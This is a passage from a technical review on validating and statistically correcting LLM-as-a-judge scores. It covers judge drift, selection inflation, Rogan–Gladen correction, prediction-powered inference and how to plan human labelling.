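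The evidence suggests that judges most need checking in these languages. The review cites one study in which agreement between judges and people was lower for Bengali and Odia. In another, GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than people when human opinions differed, especially in languages with less data or a non-Latin script. A third found poor consistency across 25 languages, with an average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3, and neither multilingual training nor a larger model directly improved it. Much of this work used models that are now old, so the gap may have narrowed, but too few researchers measure it to assume that it has.

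A single agreement figure for all languages can hide differences between them. If a judge agrees with people on 90% of 900 English outputs and 55% of 100 Nepali ones, its overall agreement is 86.5%. Detecting such differences requires having fluent speakers label outputs in each language and reporting the results separately. To label relevance or bias, annotators may also need to know the local culture. The review cites evidence that judges agree less with people on answers that depend on it.

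### New versions and prompts

An automated judge can change even when the outputs it scores do not. When a provider upgraded the model behind MagicSchool's judge of factual accuracy, the share of outputs that passed fell from 97% to 11% in one day. Rohlfs and colleagues found that the chatbot had not become less accurate. A smaller drop could easily have been mistaken for a real decline in accuracy.

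Prompts can have similar effects. In one study that Li and colleagues reviewed, an automated judge marked medical students' work leniently until the researchers explicitly told it to be stricter. Li and colleagues report that minor changes in wording can also alter the spread of scores and the quality of the judge's explanations. An agreement figure therefore applies to one version of a model with one prompt and one group of settings.

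A fixed annotated set is well suited to checking for such changes, because the developer can rerun the judge on it after every update and see which verdicts change. A set of 20 acceptable outputs would have revealed the upgrade at MagicSchool, because the judge would have gone from accepting about 19 to about two. Detecting smaller changes takes more outputs, but comparing verdicts one by one helps. If ten verdicts change from "accept" to "reject" and none changes back, the judge has almost certainly become stricter. If equal numbers change in each direction, the pass rate will stay the same even though the judge has changed.

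The developer also needs labels on fresh outputs, because the fixed set can't show whether the chatbot's outputs have changed. If agreement falls on the fixed set, the judge has changed. If it holds there but falls on fresh outputs, the cause is more likely a change in the outputs or the annotators.

The correct verdict can change over time. Li and colleagues point out that new treatments and clinical guidelines can leave a judge applying outdated criteria. Rerunning the judge on an old annotated set would not reveal this, because the labels would be out of date too. Experts would have to review the labels whenever the guidelines change.

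### Choosing the best judge on the same set

Developers usually try several models and prompts on an annotated set, then keep the combination that agrees best with the human annotators. On average, that combination's score on the set is higher than it would be on new examples of the same kind, because it came out on top partly by chance.

Suppose a developer tests 20 prompts on 100 labelled outputs, and each prompt would agree with people 80% of the time in the long run. Each score will typically be about four percentage points above or below 80%. If the prompts' errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will be about 87% on average. The developer will report that score, but the chosen prompt will agree with people only about 80% of the time on new outputs.

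For $m$ equally good judges with true agreement $p$ and $n$ outputs, the expected best score is roughly

$$p + c_m\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $c_m$ is about 1.2 for five judges, 1.9 for 20 and 2.5 for 100. More candidates increase the inflation, and more labelled outputs reduce it. With 1,000 outputs, the best of the 20 prompts would score about 82%. Prompts for the same model tend to make the same mistakes, which also makes the inflation smaller than the formula suggests. If some prompts are really better, choosing the best one is still worthwhile, but its score remains too high.

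MagicSchool's results may not carry over because the team compared models, rubrics and numbers of runs on the same 2,482 cases that it used for the final figures. Rohlfs and colleagues say that these figures need confirming on new cases. For the most serious categories, such as student safety and factual accuracy, the team considered only settings that caught every severe case. Scoring 100% on those cases was therefore a condition of selection and can't also serve as an independent test.

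Selection may also affect comparisons between old and new judges. In the software-engineering study by He and colleagues, newer models rarely beat the judges that the original researchers had found best. Those judges had already won a comparison on the same labels, so part of their lead could have been luck.

A developer can avoid inflating the agreement estimate by choosing the judge on one part of the annotated set and measuring its agreement on another. With 300 labelled outputs, the developer could use 200 to compare prompts and keep 100 to test the winner. The final estimate would be uncertain by about eight percentage points in either direction, but selection would not have inflated it. The developer should also report how many models and prompts were compared. If the winner does badly on the last 100 outputs and the developer goes back to try more prompts, the next winner needs fresh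 labels, because those 100 outputs have now influenced the selection.

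## Correcting scores for judge errors

Automated judges often err in one direction. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a study of meeting summaries, compared a judge with two annotators on completeness, conciseness and faithfulness. In 84 of the 93 cases where the annotators agreed with each other but not with the judge, the judge was too lenient. Grading more outputs with such a judge wouldn't bring its score closer to the human one. But a developer who knows how often the judge makes each kind of error can estimate what share of the outputs people would have accepted.

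### From a raw score to a corrected one

Let $\theta$ be the share of outputs that people would accept and $p$ the share that the judge accepts. With sensitivity $q_1$ and specificity $q_0$, the judge accepts a share $q_1$ of the good outputs and a share $1-q_0$ of the bad ones:

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0) = (q_0+q_1-1)\,\theta + (1-q_0).$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

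Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to automated judges.

Their main example is a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. Suppose people would accept 50% of System A's outputs and 80% of System B's. Out of 100 outputs from A, the judge accepts 45 of the 50 good ones and 15 of the 50 bad ones, for a raw score of 60%. Out of 100 from B, it accepts 72 of the 80 good ones and 6 of the 20 bad ones, for a raw score of 78%. A gap of 30 points looks like 18. The correction recovers the true figures:

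$$\frac{0.60+0.70-1}{0.60} = 0.50, \qquad \frac{0.78+0.70-1}{0.60} = 0.80.$$

This judge's scores are too high for systems with a true rate below 75% and too low for those above it. At exactly 75%, its two kinds of error cancel out.

The denominator, $q_0+q_1-1$, is Youden's $J$. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts good and bad outputs equally often. No correction is possible when $J$ is 0, because the formula divides by zero. Here $J$ is 0.6, so a real difference of 1 point between two systems appears as a difference of only 0.6 points in their raw scores.

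The formula can also give impossible estimates. This judge accepts 30% of bad outputs, so a raw score of 25% would produce a negative estimate. An estimate slightly below 0 or above 1 may be due to chance, but one far outside that range suggests that the error rates don't fit the outputs being graded. The correction applies only to the total, so it can't identify which of System A's 60 accepted outputs are the 15 bad ones.

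When there are more than two labels, the correction replaces the two error rates with a table of how often the judge gives each label for each human label. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that graded 1,000 conference papers on a six-point scale and favoured the middle grades. The correct number of "weak accepts" was 250. The judge gave about 312 on average, and the correction, based on 200 papers with known grades, brought this down to about 265. A bigger table requires more human-labelled examples, because every category must have enough of them.

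### When the judge saves labels

Developers don't know the error rates exactly. They estimate them from a calibration sample, a set of outputs that both people and the judge have labelled. If people accepted $m_1$ of these outputs and rejected $m_0$, and the judge alone graded another $n$ outputs, the variance of the corrected score is roughly

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}.$$

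The first term comes from the judged outputs and shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. The other two depend on the human labels, so judging more outputs doesn't reduce them. For System B, with 100 accepted and 100 rejected outputs in the calibration sample and unlimited judged outputs, the 95% interval is about 8 points either side of 80%.

If people had labelled 200 of System B's outputs, chosen at random, the interval would extend $1.96\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/200}$, or about 5.5 points, either side, so using the judge has made the estimate less precise. The judge is still useful if the 200 calibration labels already exist and suit the new outputs, because the corrected score requires no new labels.

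With fresh labels, the judge has to be quite accurate before this correction improves on human labels alone. Lee and colleagues derive the condition assuming a large random calibration sample and unlimited judged outputs. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85. If both are 0.90, the judge helps when the true acceptance rate is between 17% and 83%. At 0.95, the range is 6% to 94%.

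Error rates estimated from human votes on Chatbot Arena showed that none of seven current judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough to beat human labels alone. The much smaller GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval, so the task can matter more than the model.

Developers who can choose which outputs enter the calibration sample can narrow the interval a little. Lee and colleagues start with a pilot of about ten good and ten bad outputs, estimate the error rates, and then set

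$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} \approx \left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-q_0}{1-q_1}}.$$

For System B, this gives 134 good outputs and 66 bad ones, and the interval narrows from ±8.4 to ±7.7 points. This is difficult in practice because nobody knows which outputs are good until someone has labelled them.

### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses human labels only to learn the judge's error rates. If the labelled outputs are a random sample of the ones being scored, they also show directly what share people accept. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses that information. It averages the judge's verdicts over all $n$ outputs, then adds the average difference between people and the judge on the $m$ labelled ones:

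$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat{Z}_i + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(Z_j - \hat{Z}_j).$$

Suppose the judge accepts 7,800 of System B's 10,000 outputs, or 78%. People label a random 200 and accept 160, while the judge accepts 156 of the same 200. The difference is 4 in 200, or 2 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 80%. The same method works for graded scores. If the judge's average is 3.9 out of 5 and people score the sample 0.3 lower on average than the judge does, the corrected estimate is 3.6.

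A poor judge can add more noise than information. A refined version, PPI++, limits the damage with a weight $\lambda$. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes it as

$$\hat\theta = \bar{Z}_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\,(p_{\text{all}} - p_{\text{sample}}),$$

where the first term is the share of the sample that people accept, and the other two are the judge's acceptance rates on all outputs and on the sample. The formula starts with the human result and adjusts it if the judge's verdicts suggest that the sample was unusually good or bad. With $\lambda = 1$, it is the plain method. With $\lambda = 0$, it ignores the judge. The best weight falls towards 0 as $J$ does, so a useless judge does little harm.

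The table compares the methods for System B, with 200 human labels and unlimited judged outputs. The second judge has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.95 each.

| Method | Judge with 0.90 and 0.70 | Judge with 0.95 and 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, 100 good and 100 bad outputs | ±8.4 points | ±3.9 points |
| Human labels alone, random sample | ±5.5 points | ±5.5 points |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | ±5.2 points | ±3.1 points |
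| With the best weight | ±4.5 points | ±2.9 points |

With the best weight, the weaker judge makes 200 human labels as informative as about 300, and the stronger one makes them as informative as about 750. Prediction-powered inference is therefore the better choice for a fresh random sample with either judge.

### When the calibration sample differs from the test set

Often the labelled outputs aren't a random sample of the test set. People may have labelled them months ago, or a researcher may have picked extra bad outputs to study the judge's mistakes. Each correction method then depends on some property being the same in the labelled outputs and the test set.

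Suppose people would accept 50% of the calibration outputs and 80% of the test outputs, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70 on both. The table shows the results of applying five methods that Lee and colleagues compare. Conditional calibration uses the calibration outputs to estimate how often people would accept an output that the judge accepts (75% here) and one that it rejects (12.5%).

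| Method | What must stay the same | Estimate (truth: 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge score | Nothing, but the judge's errors must cancel | 78% |
| Human labels from the calibration sample | Share that people accept | 50% |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | Average difference between people and judge | 68% |
| Conditional calibration | Share of acceptances and rejections that people would accept | 61% |
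| Rogan–Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | 80% |

Prediction-powered inference makes the estimate worse because the judge's score was 10 points too high on the calibration outputs but is 2 points too low on the test outputs. The method subtracts 10 from the raw score of 78%, giving 68% when the true rate is 80%. The raw score is close only because this judge's errors nearly cancel when the true rate is around 80%. In a simulation with a true rate of 50% and calibration samples whose rates ranged from 25% to 75%, Lee and colleagues found that only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased.

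They assumed that only the share of good outputs had changed. If the test set also contains subtler faults or longer answers, sensitivity and specificity may change too, in which case Rogan–Gladen also fails. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long answers.

Prediction-powered inference assumes that the labelled outputs are a random sample of the test outputs, so drawing them at random satisfies the assumption however the judge behaves. It is therefore generally the better choice when fresh labels can be collected this way. Rogan–Gladen is better suited to older labels with a different share of good outputs, provided the judge's error rates have not changed. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* handles samples in which the human raters also differ from those at deployment, by combining their ratings with ratings from a judge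 prompted to imitate people with particular social characteristics.

### Using one system's correction for another

Developers who compare several systems would like to label one system's outputs and reuse the correction for the rest. This fails if the judge's error rates differ between systems. Suppose people would accept 80% of the outputs from both System B and a new System C, but C writes long answers, which the judge accepts more readily. The judge's sensitivity is 0.90 on B and 0.95 on C, and its specificity is 0.70 on B and 0.60 on C. The raw score for C is then 84%.

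With B's error rates, the Rogan–Gladen estimate for C is (0.84 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60, or 90%. With B's 2-point difference, prediction-powered inference gives 86%. Both methods make C look better than B when the two are equally good. Rogan–Gladen does worse here because it divides the mismatch by $J$. Fiedler gives its error in general as

$$\frac{\theta\,\Delta q_1 - (1-\theta)\,\Delta q_0}{J},$$

where $\Delta q_1$ and $\Delta q_0$ are the new system's sensitivity and specificity minus the borrowed ones, and $J$ is the borrowed one.

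Choosing a different weight for prediction-powered inference doesn't solve the problem. Fiedler proves that if the judge's error rates are the same for both systems, only a weight of $1/J$ gives the right answer for the second system, and that this weight makes the method equivalent to Rogan–Gladen.

Fiedler tested the corrections on two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The judges read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct option. The answer key supplied the true labels. The table shows the results for biology with Mistral Large as the judge.

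| Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate samples | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, so its raw scores put the wrong model ahead. Sharing Qwen's error rates made this much worse. When two systems share a correction, specificity drops out of the difference between them, leaving

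$$\hat\theta_{\text{Gemma}} - \hat\theta_{\text{Qwen}} = \frac{p_{\text{Gemma}} - p_{\text{Qwen}}}{J}.$$

Applying the same correction to all scores can widen a gap but can't reverse it, so it can't fix a ranking that the raw scores got wrong. Here it widened a gap of −12.7 by dividing it by about 0.38.

Using separate error rates avoided the false certainty, but $J$ was only 0.09 for Gemma, which made the interval too wide to use. PPI++ used the same number of labels as the shared correction and got the direction of the difference right, but overstated its size. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, gave similar results. Both judges used the same split of questions into calibration and test sets, so one unlucky split may explain both overestimates.

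Fiedler recommends comparing $J$ between systems before sharing a correction, but finding no clear difference doesn't prove that sharing is safe. On maths questions, the difference in Mistral Large's $J$ between Gemma and Qwen was −0.12, with an interval that included zero. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind Qwen, with an interval that excluded zero, when Gemma was actually 0.3 points ahead.

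A correction can work better on other systems if it is based on several. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from the National University of Singapore, describes a group of 14 judges that often accepted invalid outputs. Majority voting left errors of up to 14.8%. A regression model calibrated on human labels for five systems reduced the largest error to 1.2%, but required about 200 hours of annotation.

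### How many labels, and where to put them

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works out the number of human labels in advance, as a clinical trial would. The judge grades everything, and people label a random part. Let $n^*$ be the number of labels that would give the desired precision without a judge, $N$ the number of judged outputs, and $R^2$ the squared correlation between the human ratings and the ratings predicted from the judge's. Rearranging Kim's variance formula gives the number of human labels needed:

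$$n_{\text{human}} = \frac{N(1-R^2)}{N/n^* - R^2}.$$

For a target of $n^* = 200$ and an $R^2$ of 0.70, judging 2,000 outputs reduces the number of human labels needed to 65. Judging more outputs helps very little, because the number never falls below $n^*(1-R^2)$, which is 60 here. The judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70 has an $R^2$ of only 0.34 on System B, so using it would still require about 137 human labels.

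The lower limit also shows when a judge isn't worth using. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends discarding the judge's scores if the squared correlation is under 0.2. At that level, even unlimited judging saves at most a fifth of the labels. *The RAT* (2026) presents a statistical model for evaluating systems that answer from documents they retrieve. Its GPT-4o mini judge accepted so many bad outputs that adding the judge's verdicts to 200 human-labelled examples did little to reduce the uncertainty.

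Kim's formula needs an $R^2$ from a pilot study, and small pilots can misestimate it. If a developer plans for 0.70 and the true value is 0.50, the 65 labels will be about as informative as 126 human labels alone, instead of the planned 200. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low $R^2$.

The developer can also keep labelling until the estimate is precise enough. Ordinary confidence intervals become unreliable if the developer checks them repeatedly and stops when they look good. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) proposes intervals that allow repeated checking. In simulations, they remained valid even when all the judges failed together on about 8% of the items. The intervals are valid because the outputs for human labelling are chosen randomly, and the judges' accuracy affects only how many labels are needed.

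Dividing human labels unevenly among kinds of output can help if the judge is better on some kinds than on others. Kim cites work by Aakriti Kumar and colleagues in which agreement between experts and judges on 21 aspects of empathic communication ranged from a weighted kappa of 0.17 to 0.86. In Kim's example, a judge grades two groups of 500 outputs, with an $R^2$ of 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. The best plan for a target of 200 uses 94 human labels, with 33 in the first group and 61 in the second. A plan with 150 in the first group and 45 in the second uses 195 labels and is no more precise.

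By the same formula, labelling both groups at an equal rate would take about 101 labels, so the best plan saves only seven. An even spread is a safe default unless the judge's accuracy differs greatly between groups. With an uneven spread, the analysis must weight each label by the inverse of its chance of selection. An output with a one-in-ten chance counts ten times, and one with a one-in-two chance counts twice. The same weighting lets a developer label extra outputs that the judge rejected, where faults are easier to find.

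### Sparse overlap between annotators

If ten annotators each label a different set of 100 outputs, the 1,000 labels are plenty for estimating the judge's error rates, but each output has only one human label. The developer therefore can't calculate how well the annotators agree with one another, or tell whether a mismatch between the judge and an annotator reflects the judge's error or that annotator's habit.

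A related problem arises when each annotator labels very few items. For *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 annotators each rated ten pairs of texts. The researchers applied the alternative annotator test by Calderon and colleagues, which compares the judge with each annotator separately. Ten pairs per annotator were far too few for those comparisons, so the researchers instead reported how often, across all annotators, the judge did at least as well as the held-out annotator.

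The later test by Omar and colleagues avoids this problem by comparing whole panels. In simulations, its results were nearly the same whether each annotator labelled one item or all of them. It still needs at least three human labels on every item, though using more than three helped only modestly.

SnipVote's AI-generated summary of *LLM Judge Validation Under Sparse Overlap* (2026) may contain errors, but it gives error rates for sets in which few items have more than one label. When pairs of annotators shared 5% of their items, decisions about whether to use a judge were wrong 25% of the time, and the choice of the best of ten judges was wrong 65% of the time. The summary recommends an overlap of about 25%, or more for borderline judges, with the shared items spread across informative groups of outputs.

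Labelling outputs a second time leaves less money for labelling new ones. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result by Dorner and Hardt that, under certain assumptions about yes/no comparisons, a large budget can be better spent on labelling new items than on relabelling old ones. A reasonable compromise is to have one person label most of the sample to correct the score, and several people label a random part of it to measure the human baseline. For example, labelling 200 outputs once and 50 of them twice more takes 300 labels.

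### What a validation report should state

Fiedler gives a checklist for reporting judged results, which covers the estimation method, the calibration design and the judge's error rates. Together with the points above, it suggests that a validation report should state:

- the judge's model version, prompt and settings, and how the developer handled replies that a program couldn't read;
- which systems produced the labelled outputs, how the developer selected them, and each output's chance of selection if the chances were unequal;
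- how many people labelled each output, how the developer pooled their labels, and how well they agreed on the outputs they shared;
- the four counts of matching and differing labels, separately for each system, from outputs that played no part in choosing the judge;
- the judge's raw acceptance rate and the number of outputs behind it;
- the correction method, whether systems shared a correction, and an interval that includes the uncertainty from both the judged outputs and the human labels.

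The four counts matter most because readers can use them to correct the judge's score. For the first section's made-up set of 200 outputs, they give a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.65. If the same judge then accepts 85% of 5,000 new outputs, the corrected score is (0.85 + 0.65 − 1) / 0.60, or 83%, with an interval of about 77% to 90%. If the 200 were a random sample of the new outputs, readers could use prediction-powered inference instead. People accepted 160 of the 200 and the judge accepted 166, a difference of −3 percentage points. Adding this to the judge's 85% gives 82%.

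Neither calculation can be done from the 89% agreement alone. A judge whose sensitivity and specificity were both 0.89 would also agree with people 89% of the time, but correcting the same raw score of 85% for that judge's errors would give 95%.
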